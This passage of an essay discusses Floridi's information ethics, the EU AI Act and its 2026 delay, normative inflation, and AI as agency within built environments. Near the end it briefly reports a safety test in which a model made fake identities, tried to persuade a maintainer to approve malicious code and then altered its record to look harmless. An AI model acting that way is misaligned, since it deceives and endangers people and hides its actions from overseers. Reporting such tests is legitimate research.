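Deletion would destroy a unique informational object, so it conflicts with law 0. Floridi says it would be silly to call destroying an old copy of a database a crime, but if two worlds differed only in that one had lost a unique database, the other would be very slightly better. In this case, deletion would also remove the risk of a leak, which could seriously harm the patients. They are informational entities too and have far more worth than their records, so law 1 favours deletion. Law 2 supports deletion if the dataset itself is a form of pollution, but if the names have contaminated an otherwise good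 dataset, it supports removing only the names. Law 3 mostly opposes deletion because it would reduce the quantity and variety of information.

Floridi's grading of actions helps a little. Deletion breaks law 0, so it can't be good without qualification, but it might still be good on balance. To find out, the group would have to weigh the loss of the records against the danger to the patients, and the laws don't specify how much weight to give each. An entropy structure could, but the patients and the researchers would probably write different ones.

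The group can't classify the dataset as evil under Floridi's theory, because he holds that only actions, which he models as messages, can be evil. An object can at worst be worthless. The theft was therefore evil, and publishing the records would be too, but the file still has some claim to respect. This suggests locking the file away instead of deleting it, but keeping it would leave the patients exposed to another theft.

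Capurro had raised a version of this problem by arguing that the laws forbid people to delete viruses and spam. Floridi protested that nobody could be foolish enough to believe that, and that Capurro had confused Floridi's concept of entropy with Shannon's. But a virus is an informational object in Floridi's own sense, so the protest doesn't answer the objection. Floridi's distinction between objects and messages is a better answer, since a virus damages other files when it runs. Capurro finds the distinction unclear, and it helps less with the psychiatric records, which do no damage until somebody uses them.

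Capurro's article also casts doubt on law 3 by mentioning the debate over whether people have a right not to know their genetic status. More and better information is no improvement for someone who has decided not to learn whether she carries the gene for an incurable disease.

Most people would probably side with the patients, because the patients never agreed to this and a leak could harm them badly. Neither reason depends on the worth of informational objects.

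### Whether AI governance needs the metaphysics

A regulator could therefore order the group to delete the records, or at least the names, without taking a view on the worth of databases. Himma argues that even the four laws don't require information to have intrinsic value. He points out that property has only instrumental value, yet societies protect it strongly and often think it wrong for people to waste their own. If information is at least as useful to people as property, that is enough reason to protect it.

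Floridi partly agrees. In a note to his article on intrinsic value, he says that his arguments are for philosophically minded readers, and that reluctant policy-makers will respond more easily to arguments about human interests. In 2008 he added that people can treat the infosphere well for selfish or economic reasons. He thought, for example, that the death penalty was losing support in the United States because of its cost rather than its immorality, and he welcomed the change anyway. The five principles for AI that he later promoted in policy work fit this strategy, since they are mainly about human well-being, autonomy and fairness.

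Human-centred principles fit Floridi's philosophy less well. In his reply to Doyle, he writes that humanity is too powerful and too fallible "to afford such a human-centric approach", and hopes that people will one day define crimes against the earth and against reality. If human-centred principles are only a convenient way to persuade officials, they ought to lead to roughly the same decisions as the theory behind them. Where the decisions differ, Floridi has to say whether the principles or the theory should take precedence.

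Hofkirchner (2010), in *How to design the infosphere*, doubts that Floridi's project is adequate to the present stage of human history. He sees the information age as a crisis in which human evolution as a whole is at stake, and thinks that getting through it depends on shaping information technology well. His vision of a "Global Sustainable Information Society" gives designers the goal of securing humanity's future, whereas the goal in Floridi's information ethics is the flourishing of everything that exists.

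In practice the two standards will often lead to the same judgement, because people depend on so much of the infosphere. They differ most clearly over things nobody needs. Suppose a company has the only copy of ten years of machine logs, which contain no personal data and which no one will ever want to read. Under information ethics the company has a slight reason to keep them, but under a human-centred principle it has none. Storage takes money and electricity, which would easily outweigh a slight reason, so a regulator would rarely notice the difference.

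Data protection conflicts more seriously with law 3. Regulators often protect people by making companies collect less data about them, but under law 3, more information and more varied information are improvements. Floridi could reply that intrusive data collection degrades the people it describes, and that they matter more than the data. This is a good reply, but it puts people first because of their dignity, which a human-centred regulator already recognises.

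The burden of proof in information ethics is the part most worth keeping for governance. Floridi presumes that people need a reason to destroy or degrade something, but not to keep it. The psychiatric patients could easily meet this burden. A regulator could adopt the rule for the last copies of public datasets on purely human grounds, because nobody can reverse the deletion or ask future generations what they will need.

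## How ethics reaches law and practice

A moral argument for keeping the last copy of a public dataset has no effect until somebody acts on it. In his 2018 article on soft ethics and the governance of the digital, Floridi explains how such arguments come to influence law and practice. He distinguishes digital ethics, digital regulation and digital governance. Digital ethics is the study of moral problems about data, algorithms and related practices, and of good solutions to them. Digital regulation is the relevant law. Digital governance, in the narrow sense, is how organisations manage information, for example through a hospital's rules on who may correct a patient's record. Some governance is only coordination, such as agreeing on a date format, and raises no moral or legal questions.

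Regulation shapes governance by requiring compliance, as when a hospital writes its rules to meet data protection law. Ethics shapes both regulation and governance through moral evaluation. Patients can ask whether the law is fair and whether the hospital treats them decently within it. Floridi compares the law to the rules of a game, which define the legal moves but don't show a player how to win. Winning in this comparison means a better society, so he considers compliance necessary but not enough.

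### The normative cascade

Floridi describes a "normative cascade" in which ethics constrains law, law constrains organisations, and organisations constrain people. It starts with people's judgements about what is good or wrong, which shape public opinion. Public opinion determines what people will accept and so what politicians can do, and legislators turn some of those views into enforceable rules. The rules limit what businesses and public bodies may do, and their products and procedures limit what customers and citizens can do.

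Suppose many people come to think it wrong for a social network to keep the photographs of someone who has left. Parliament then requires networks to delete them on request. The network adds a button that lets users delete their photographs, which the old design prevented. People start this process as citizens who decide what kind of society they want, and they live with the result as users.

Floridi claims that digital ethics already influences technology "much more than any other force", but he doesn't compare it with money or military rivalry. Influence also runs the other way, since companies lobby legislators and successful products change what people regard as normal. Floridi himself writes that the digital revolution transforms people's views about values. The cascade is more convincing as an account of who can overrule whom, because a parliament can overrule a company and voters can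 replace a parliament, however hard the company has tried to influence them.

He adds that the cascade mainly becomes obvious in a backlash, when the public rejects a solution, possibly a good one.

### Data centres on the ballot

The United States had such a backlash in 2026. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, which house the computers that run AI and other online services. According to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), voters favoured limits in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have helped developers or expressed support. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centres.

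Voters had reasons both to support and to oppose data centers. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, mentions jobs, investment and property tax revenue as attractions, and water and electricity demand, noise, land use and pressure on local grids as worries. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds worries about local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure.

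In most of these places, voters made the law directly, without a legislature. They approved five outright bans, twelve partial ones and three six-month moratoriums, all three in Maine. Other towns set conditions. Bonatesta reports that Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for any development that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts of power or use more than half a million gallons of water a day. Perry, Ohio, requires developers of very large data centres to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives. In Floridi's logic of design, Perry has added a requirement that several projects could meet, while a full ban leaves a developer with no solution.

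The votes prove less than the score of 40 to 1 suggests, because they were held only where the issue had already reached the ballot, and those places are not a fair sample of the country. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that describes all 41 measures as restrictions, although 13 favoured development. Nine were also non-binding, including all seven in Illinois. But there are signs of wider opposition. Trapnell cites a university poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Sherrod Brown, who made the issue central to his Senate campaign in Ohio, defeated Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers".

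It is less clear that ethics started this cascade. A resident who votes against a data centre because of her electricity bill may not be making a moral judgement. Floridi describes ethics as the place where people decide what kind of society they want to live in, which covers her vote but also almost any political preference. The results also do not show whether these towns rejected good projects, since that depends on the benefits they gave up. The effect on companies is local too, because a developer can apply to build in the next county.

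### Hard and soft ethics

Floridi prefers that people use the cascade before anything goes wrong. Hard ethics is moral argument that shapes or challenges the law. His examples are the campaign against apartheid in South Africa and support for an Icelandic law that makes employers prove they offer equal pay. Soft ethics is moral argument about what to do beyond what the law already requires, without trying to change the law or get around it.

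In *Soft Ethics*, a shorter companion article, Floridi (2018) gives one principle for hard ethics and one for soft ethics. In hard ethics, someone can have a duty to do what the law forbids. He calls this the Rosa Parks Principle, after the woman who broke the law by refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. In soft ethics, a duty holds only where the law allows the action. He calls this the Matthew Principle, after the gospel passage about rendering to Caesar the things that are Caesar's.

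The same claim can belong to hard or soft ethics, depending on its purpose. Arguing to parliament that employers should tell rejected job applicants why software turned them down is hard ethics. Making the same argument to an employer is soft ethics if the law neither requires nor forbids such explanations. If parliament then makes explanations compulsory, giving them becomes compliance, and soft ethics concerns what employers should do beyond that.

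The introduction to a symposium on Floridi's 2023 book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, held by the online forum Syndicate, defines hard ethics as the laws people must obey. That confuses a moral argument with the law that results from it. Floridi also blurs this distinction in one of his replies in the symposium, where he associates hard ethics with "immutable principles and moral absolutes". By his 2018 definition, an argument for a temporary, experimental law would be hard ethics too.

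Floridi draws the space of soft ethics as a trapezoid with an open top. The base stands for what is feasible, and it widens as technology improves. One side stands for legal compliance and the other for human rights, which need their own side because governments can pass laws that violate them. In a country with such laws, it wouldn't be enough for a company to obey the law. The top is open because there is no limit to how much good an organisation may do. For example, an employer's software could rank applicants by anything that predicts their performance, but human rights rule out ranking them by race, and data protection law rules out many uses of their medical records. Within these limits, the employer can still choose to explain rejections, offer a human review or publish the software's error rate.

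Floridi thought that soft ethics suited the European Union (EU) and few other places, because it works properly only where the law is already morally sound. In the EU, he thought, any ethical approach took human rights and the Charter of Fundamental Rights as its minimum. He wrote that organisations in China, North Korea and Russia operate in contexts that disregard human rights. He thought the United States needed hard ethics to change some existing rules, such as those on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike.

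Sorting whole countries in this way is cruder than the theory requires, since it would be enough to judge whether each law already protects people adequately. A hospital in Texas can treat patients' data better than American law requires while other people campaign to improve that law, and some European laws are bad. In 2018 the EU had no law written specifically for AI, so even there much of the work AI needed was hard ethics.

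### Interpreting the GDPR

Floridi's main example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It has 99 binding articles and 173 non-binding recitals that explain the reasons for the articles. Hard ethics influenced the negotiations that produced both. The articles leave grey areas, especially where technology moves fast, as with face recognition and deepfakes. Courts and the European Data Protection Board use the recitals to interpret the articles, but the recitals also need interpreting. Floridi would interpret them using soft ethics, which must be consistent with the hard ethics behind the law. The final element in his scheme is the effect of the articles on businesses and everyone else.

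When software alone makes certain important decisions about people, Article 22 of the GDPR lets them ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. Recital 71 also mentions a right to an explanation, which Article 22 omits. Whether a bank owes a rejected borrower an explanation therefore depends partly on how much weight interpreters give the recital.

Soft ethics is used in two ways in this example. A bank that explains its refusals without waiting for a court to require it is going beyond compliance, which fits the definition. But an ethical framework that helps a court interpret Recital 71 also helps decide what compliance requires. If the court adopts the interpretation the framework supports, every bank has to follow it.

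In the Syndicate symposium, Alexander Kriebitz and Christoph Lütge argue that ethics is also useful before compliance, when it identifies the morally important features of an AI system, and during compliance, when it helps a company choose safeguards and meet its legal duties. They distinguish ethics from fundamental rights, which they call a second pillar of AI regulation. Ethicists identified troubling features of AI, such as its opacity and its dependence on data, but often left words like "fairness" vague. Fundamental rights give a clearer idea of what counts as harm in a particular setting, so European legislators used them to decide which uses of AI to ban and which to treat as high-risk.

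Fundamental rights do not belong entirely to hard ethics because, as Kriebitz and Lütge point out, they directly bind states, not companies. What a company ought to do about them depends on its leverage. A small firm that buys hiring software can do much less about the software's biases than the developer can. Floridi agreed with Kriebitz and Lütge that ethics as a whole covers more than what comes after compliance, and said that his distinction between hard and soft ethics becomes helpful only once laws are in place. This sensible concession makes soft ethics a narrower idea than the titles of his 2018 articles suggest.

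Ugo Pagallo, another contributor, objects that Floridi overlooks soft law, the non-binding guidelines, opinions and recommendations that authorities issue. He also thinks compliance comes in degrees, so ethical principles could help an organisation comply well instead of barely. On his account, no sharp line separates the law from soft ethics.

### From five principles to the AI Act

The route from ethics to law is easiest to follow for the EU's AI Act. It begins in February 2018 with AI4People, a European initiative whose scientific committee Floridi chaired. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared six existing statements of AI principles, including those of the Asilomar conference in California and a British House of Lords committee, and reduced the 47 principles in them to five.

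Four of these principles come from medical ethics. Beneficence means that AI should promote the well-being of people and the planet. Non-maleficence means avoiding harm, whether accidental or deliberate, and includes protecting privacy. Autonomy means that people keep the power to choose which decisions to hand over to machines and can take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. Justice means sharing the benefits of AI, correcting unfair discrimination and not creating new harms, such as damage to social insurance.

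The committee added explicability, which combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?"). A small number of people design systems that affect nearly everyone, and few outsiders can see how these systems work. The other four principles therefore depend on this one. To judge whether a system for granting parole is just, for example, people need some understanding of why it recommends release.

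Principles this general leave most disputes open, as Kriebitz and Lütge's remark about fairness suggests. The committee's 20 recommendations were more specific and mixed hard and soft approaches. Floridi and colleagues proposed an EU oversight agency similar to the European Medicines Agency, audits for bias and an "AI ombudsperson" to handle complaints. They also wanted self-regulatory codes of conduct for people who work with data and AI, which they hoped would restrain companies from manipulating users' attention. People from IBM Research, the internet company Naver and the trade association DigitalEurope co-wrote the paper, so the industry that a law would constrain helped to write the principles.

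The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, of which Floridi was a member, published ethics guidelines in April 2019. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

It is harder to establish how much of the Act comes from AI4People. In the 2026 paper *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, Floridi writes that the Act drew on principles developed first by AI4People and then by the expert group, and he discloses his part in both. Kriebitz and Lütge also credit the two groups with a strong effect on the European approach. Neither account traces particular articles of the Act to particular principles. The Act contains transparency duties that resemble explicability, and it provides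 for a European AI Office with supervisory powers, but transparency and accountability already appeared in the statements that AI4People summarised. It is safer to say that AI4People helped assemble a consensus that legislators then relied on.

### The Act at the end of 2026

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, are legal but must meet extra requirements. Some other systems have only transparency requirements, and most have none.

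These rules take effect in stages, and the EU has already changed the timetable. The regulation that changed it, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), passed Parliament on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI*, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The timetable is now as follows.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
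|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; most provisions on governance and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
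| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring, education and credit (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The European Union says the delay happened mainly because member states were slow to set up authorities to enforce the high-risk rules and because the technical standards were not ready. Standards matter because a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The cascade stalled between law and organisations because companies knew they would have duties but lacked the detailed standards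 for meeting them.

The Omnibus also relaxed some duties. Companies must now take measures to help their staff understand AI, but no longer have to ensure that they understand it well enough. High-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates are mostly exempt from the rules unless their makers significantly change the design, so later dates exempt more systems. Public authorities' systems have until August 2030 to comply. But the Omnibus also made the Act stricter by banning "nudification" apps and similar systems. The ban covers both systems that developers intend for this purpose and those that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards.

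Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only give the EU more time. She thinks the Act overregulates and places too many demands on high-risk systems. People who want stronger protection can instead dislike the delay because, for example, a job applicant whose CV goes through sorting software has to wait sixteen months longer than originally scheduled for the Act's protection.

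### When soft ethics excuses inaction

Until laws catch up, better conduct depends on organisations doing more than the law requires. Floridi argues that ethical thinking gives them a "dual advantage". They can spot uses of technology that the public will welcome, and they can avoid expensive mistakes that are legal but unacceptable. He cites the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data as an example. The developers who lost votes in Ohio may have made similar mistakes, if they could have won residents over by offering the guarantees that Perry now demands.

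Voluntary ethics can give companies an excuse to avoid regulation. A company with a code of conduct and an ethics board can tell legislators that it is already dealing with the problem. Floridi's definition of soft ethics excludes using ethics to bypass the law, but outsiders often can't tell whether a company publishes a code to improve its conduct or to prevent legislation.

Floridi's 2019 article on five risks of being unethical describes ethics shopping, in which an organisation picks the principles that suit what it already does; ethics bluewashing, in which it appears more ethical than it is; and ethics lobbying, in which it uses ethics to delay or weaken legislation. In 2021 he argued that the era of self-regulation in the digital industry was over and that hard law had to replace it.

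In his 2026 paper, Floridi reviews the initiatives of 2004 to 2019, including Facebook's codes of conduct, Google's advisory council on the right to be forgotten and the AI ethics board that Google set up in 2019 and soon abandoned. He writes that none of them really changed how top executives behaved. In his view, the approach was reasonable at first but became "an unintentional licence for inaction", and the remedy was hard law, including the GDPR and the AI Act. He was an adviser or member in all the initiatives he names, and adds "Mea culpa". His involvement gives his verdict some weight, though he offers no evidence of what the companies would have done without the initiatives.

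This is a change from 2018, when AI4People recommended self-regulatory codes. Floridi still supports soft ethics, but with a condition: going beyond the law means something only if people take the law seriously.

### Normative inflation

The 2026 paper extends this lesson to international agreements. Researchers had counted 84 documents setting out AI ethics principles by 2019, and governments have since added more. In November 2023, 28 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Meetings in Seoul and Paris produced further statements, and in 2026, 88 countries and international organisations adopted a declaration in New Delhi.

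When governments issue more declarations without more enforcement, each declaration has less effect on what people expect and do. Floridi calls this normative inflation, by analogy with a central bank that issues more money without any growth in production, so that each coin buys less. He also adapts Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf, in which the villagers learn to distrust the boy because there is no wolf. In AI governance the danger is real every time, but people stop responding because they have learned that nobody will act on the warning.

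He thinks such declarations can be worse than nothing. They take up campaigners' and experts' time, and they let the public believe that someone is in charge. He calls this the governance illusion. One of his examples is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that unlawfully averaged incomes to claim debts from welfare recipients. He says it took place in a jurisdiction that had formally adopted AI ethics principles. But the scheme began in 2016, and Australia published its national AI ethics principles only in late 2019, so Robodebt is weak evidence that the principles created a false sense of security.

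Floridi does not condemn all soft law. Iterative soft law moves step by step towards binding rules, as decades of non-binding data protection frameworks did before the GDPR. Substitutive soft law takes the place of enforcement. To tell which kind they are drafting, he suggests that negotiators look for four indicators:

- a sunset clause, which makes the text lapse on a set date, or a mechanism for reviewing it
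- an explicit statement that the text prepares for a binding instrument, with a timeline
- specific responsibilities for identifiable actors, instead of general principles for everyone
- some duty to monitor or report

By this test, he judges the texts from the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi AI summits and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics to be mainly substitutive. He makes a partial exception for the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, because its members already review one another's policies.

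The test is less decisive than it looks. Floridi describes the four indicators as necessary but not sufficient, yet he calls an instrument "almost certainly substitutive" only if it lacks all of them. The second, weaker version is better, because AI4People would fail the first. Its paper was presented as a living document and addressed several proposals to the EU, but it set no timeline for legislation and required nobody to report on progress. It still contributed to a law, because the EU had the power to legislate and used it. A declaration's effect may depend more on who is ready to act on it than on what it contains.

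Floridi says his argument would fail if successive declarations turned out to make binding agreements more likely. Finding out may take a long time. He compares AI with nuclear weapons, for which the Non-Proliferation Treaty took from 1945 until 1968. But he argues that AI changes too fast to wait that long, and that the states and companies best able to unite the system benefit from keeping it divided.

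He ends with three design criteria for serious international governance. Delegated competence means that an identifiable body, or a coordinated group of bodies, has a recognised mandate to set standards with practical consequences for those who ignore them. Epistemic integration means combining knowledge about safety, rights, economics and security, so that separate bodies don't each write their own norms. Credible consequences means that people have reason to expect monitoring, reporting, review and, if necessary, sanctions.

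The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025, does fairly well on epistemic integration. But it is advisory and can't compel disclosure or punish anyone. Floridi concedes that better design can't settle real disagreements between major powers. He thinks narrow agreements on catastrophic risks are more feasible, since even rivals have an interest in avoiding catastrophe.

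Floridi rates the AI Act more highly because it has binding duties, penalties and an AI Office with delegated powers, though it covers only one region and its enforcement record is uncertain. The Omnibus makes the Act's consequences somewhat less credible, because a company that must comply by December 2027 has already seen its deadline postponed once, days before it fell due, and may wait to see whether it moves again. The EU had a good reason to postpone the high-risk dates, since the standards were missing, and the Act's first eight bans have applied since February 2025.

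## AI as agency without intelligence, and the environments built to suit it

The AI Act sorts AI systems largely by what people use them for, so a regulator can apply it without deciding whether any of them understands anything. This fits Floridi's view that AI is a new form of agency, meaning a capacity to act successfully, and involves no intelligence. According to *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his lectures, he thinks this matters for design and regulation, and that debating whether AI "really" thinks is a distraction.

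Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, applied the idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and concluded that "we have liberated agency from intelligence." He argued that these models work statistically on the form of texts, while people work with their meaning. When he asked ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, he got what he called a "kindly idiotic" answer. He thought the models did more than parrot their material, because they combine it in new ways, and he compared them to lazy students who assemble a coherent essay from a dozen references without understanding much.

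Floridi considers ChatGPT an agent in a more interesting sense than a wave that flattens a sandcastle, because the wave changes the world but can't learn to do so better. ChatGPT's developers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to how well its outputs score. In 2004, Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed three features of agency, which Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes as progressively more demanding. Interactivity means that a system and its environment affect each other. Autonomy means that the system can change its own state without an outside trigger, and adaptability means that experience can change the rules by which it does so. A program that learns chess by playing has all three.

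In a published conversation (Floridi, Schismenos and Perperidis, 2025), Floridi defended the thesis with two analogies. In the first, a visitor who finds clean dishes in Floridi's kitchen can't tell whether he or the dishwasher cleaned them, and would be wrong to infer that both work in the same way. In the second, a machine assembles a million-piece puzzle of Raphael's *School of Athens* on a transparent screen. Someone watching from the picture side sees philosophers and sky appear and assumes that the machine knows what it is depicting, but the machine has only the blank backs of the pieces and is matching their shapes.

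Floridi agrees with the philosopher John Searle that computers handle syntax (how symbols combine) but not semantics (what they mean). In Floridi's view, bees and dogs have a simple semantics of signals, but only people use language to make sense of the world, for example by seeing a place as a jungle rather than a garden.

The 2023 version of the thesis relied partly on the models' mistakes as evidence. That evidence is unnecessary in the 2025 version, which implies that we can learn nothing from even a perfect result about how the machine produced it. This makes the thesis easier to maintain as AI improves, but also harder to test.

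### Fitting the world to the machine

In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, Floridi (2022) attributes machines' success mostly to their surroundings rather than to intelligence. He writes that while people speculated about superintelligence, they filled the world with sensors, data and applications that suit machines, a process he calls enveloping. The term comes from robotics, where an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach (Floridi, 2013).

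Washing dishes the way a person does would be hard for a machine. It would have to tell a wine glass from a saucepan, hold each one safely, find the dirt and judge how hard to scrub. Engineers avoided these problems by building a watertight box that holds the dishes apart in racks and sprays them with hot water and detergent. The dishwasher needs little more than a pump, a heater and a timer. It doesn't have to recognise a glass, because a person has already put the glass in the right place. Manufacturers have also adapted dishes to suit the machine, and owners still wash unsuitable items, such as wooden spoons, by hand.

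The industrial robot's work cell is designed on the same principle, on a larger scale. To weld a car door in an ordinary workshop, a robot would need to find the door, work out its angle and avoid anyone walking past. In a work cell, a clamp holds every door in the same position and a fence keeps people out, so the robot can repeat one set of movements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes typical industrial robots as following fixed scripts with minimal sensing and no learning or reasoning. Factories were installing around 500,000 of them a year by 2019.

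Floridi describes the general method as turning difficult tasks into complex ones. A difficult task takes skill, like ironing a shirt, while a complex task takes many computational steps. Computers can handle enormous complexity, so a designer can add many steps if that removes the need for skill.

Floridi also distinguishes between two kinds of rules, a distinction that the Syndicate symposium on his 2023 book discusses at length. The rules of chess are constitutive, because they define every possible move. Football's rules are constraining, because people can kick a ball without them and the rules only forbid some actions. Floridi argues that if people can turn an activity into a game with constitutive rules, AI can generate its own training data and become the best player in the world. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, did this in chess by playing against itself, starting with only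 the rules.

### Robotaxis and online shops

City traffic is more like football than chess. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reduces the difficulty by choosing where its cars drive. In 2025 it carried passengers with nobody at the wheel in parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and it mapped the streets in detail before opening each area. The maps make it easier for the cars to find lanes, kerbs and traffic lights. Waymo did not change the streets, so its cars still have to cope with cyclists and double-parked vans, which takes far more ability than a welding robot needs.

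On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped and blocked traffic. Waymo said that its cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the software sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. The envelope, meaning the environment built to suit the cars, therefore included the city's electricity supply and the remote staff.

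Companies are also adapting online shops. Checkout pages are designed for people, and an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) may have trouble with a pop-up or a badly labelled button. In September 2025 OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released a protocol that lets a shop send an agent its prices and delivery options as structured data and take the order the same way. The agent no longer has to interpret the page, but the shop has to maintain this interface as well as its website.

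### People as interfaces

Floridi worries that people will do too much of the adapting. In his 2023 book, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, he compares people and AI to a married couple. AI is the partner who does more and more of the housework but is stubborn and inflexible, while people are the clever, adaptable partner who is increasingly lazy. Because only the adaptable partner can change, their life together is gradually arranged around what the inflexible one can manage.

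Floridi puts the ethical question in Kant's terms: are people the purpose of enveloping or a means to it? They are a means when they supply judgement that a machine lacks. Waymo's remote staff do this, and so did the contractors in Kenya who, as Floridi notes, labelled harmful content to help train ChatGPT for less than $2 an hour. The work left many of them traumatised. Customers can also become means, since to an advertiser, Floridi says, a customer is an interface between a seller and a bank account.

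Acting as an interface for a machine isn't always degrading. It matters whether the people who adapt also benefit, and whether they could have refused. Someone who loads a dishwasher spends five minutes on it and then has the evening free. The Kenyan contractors got far less out of the arrangement than the company that used their work.

The difference between the two kinds of rules leads to another drawback. Suppose a welfare office replaces interviews with an online form so that software can process claims. A claimant could tell an official about any circumstance, and the official could decide whether it counted. The form accepts only the circumstances on its list, so a claimant whose landlord keeps her post has nowhere to say so, even though nobody has forbidden her to mention it. The form's rules are constitutive, like those of chess, because they define the possible moves rather than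 restrict what people can already do, as the rules of football do. In his reply to Massimo Durante in the Syndicate symposium, Floridi warns that citizens may end up in political spaces whose constitutive rules they have neither noticed nor meaningfully consented to.

Before the office makes the change, it should therefore find out what claimants can do in an interview that they couldn't do on the form. It should also ask:

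- Who will do the extra work of fitting cases to the system, and do those people gain from it?
- What happens when something outside the design occurs, and are there enough staff to deal with many such cases at once?
- Can people still use the old route, and could the office restore it if the new one failed?
- Would a more capable system make the adaptation unnecessary in a year or two?

A regulator could require written answers for public services, where claimants can't switch to another provider. The last question has become more important as AI has improved. An office that strips down its procedures to suit a weak system may still have those worse procedures after it buys a stronger one.

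### Mathematics and agents in 2026

In 2023 Floridi mentioned that language models struggled with simple mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me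 near the finish line".

This result fits the theory of enveloping better than it might seem. As in chess, fixed rules determine which steps in a Lean proof are legal, and a computer can check them without understanding what a prime number is. Mathematicians had already built much of the envelope by spending years translating definitions and theorems into Lean. Floridi's account of games suggests that AI should excel in such a setting. But a checker can only reject bad steps, and trying steps at random would never produce a proof this long. Lean therefore explains why people can trust Claude's result better than it explains how Claude reached it.

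Models also act in settings that nobody has turned into a game, where tasks such as winning a stranger's trust have no list of legal moves. Fourie describes a cybersecurity test that Britain's AI Security Institute ran on Mythos 5, a then-unreleased Anthropic model. In pursuit of its goal, the model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to talk one maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

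Floridi could reply that the model was still working in the infosphere, where messages, code and identities are all digital. He would be right that a machine can operate much more easily in software than in a kitchen. But people designed most websites and programs for other people, and those websites and programs were just as digital in 2019, when language models could do very little with them. Since then, the models have changed much more than the websites. If every digital setting counts as an envelope, enveloping can explain why AI advanced faster in offices than in kitchens, but not why it advanced so far in seven years.

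An AI system's surroundings still affect how well it works. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A program can pass or fail a test, and a proof checker can accept or reject a proof, but no quick test can establish whether a city has a good housing policy. This suggests that the envelope is now useful less for making a task easier to carry out, as the work cell does, than for making the result easier to check, as Lean does. Someone who wants reliable work from an AI agent may now gain more from writing good tests than from simplifying the agent's surroundings. People will be tempted to replace open-ended goals with ones that are easy to test, as when a school judges its teaching by exam scores alone.

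### What the evidence says about intelligence

AI's reliance on environments built to suit it doesn't show that it lacks intelligence. People also do better with marked roads, clear instructions and quick feedback, and surgeons need operating theatres. Success outside such an environment doesn't prove that a machine is intelligent either, if Floridi is right that very different processes can produce the same result. He therefore needs a separate argument for his claim that AI lacks intelligence.

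Floridi has to show that a machine can handle the form of a text as well as a large language model does without representing anything of what the text is about. The dishwasher analogy doesn't show this. We know that a dishwasher doesn't wash up as a person does because engineers designed its jets and can inspect them, but researchers understand much less about what happens inside a large language model. The puzzle analogy assumes even more, because a jigsaw's manufacturer cuts the pieces so that their shapes alone determine where they go.

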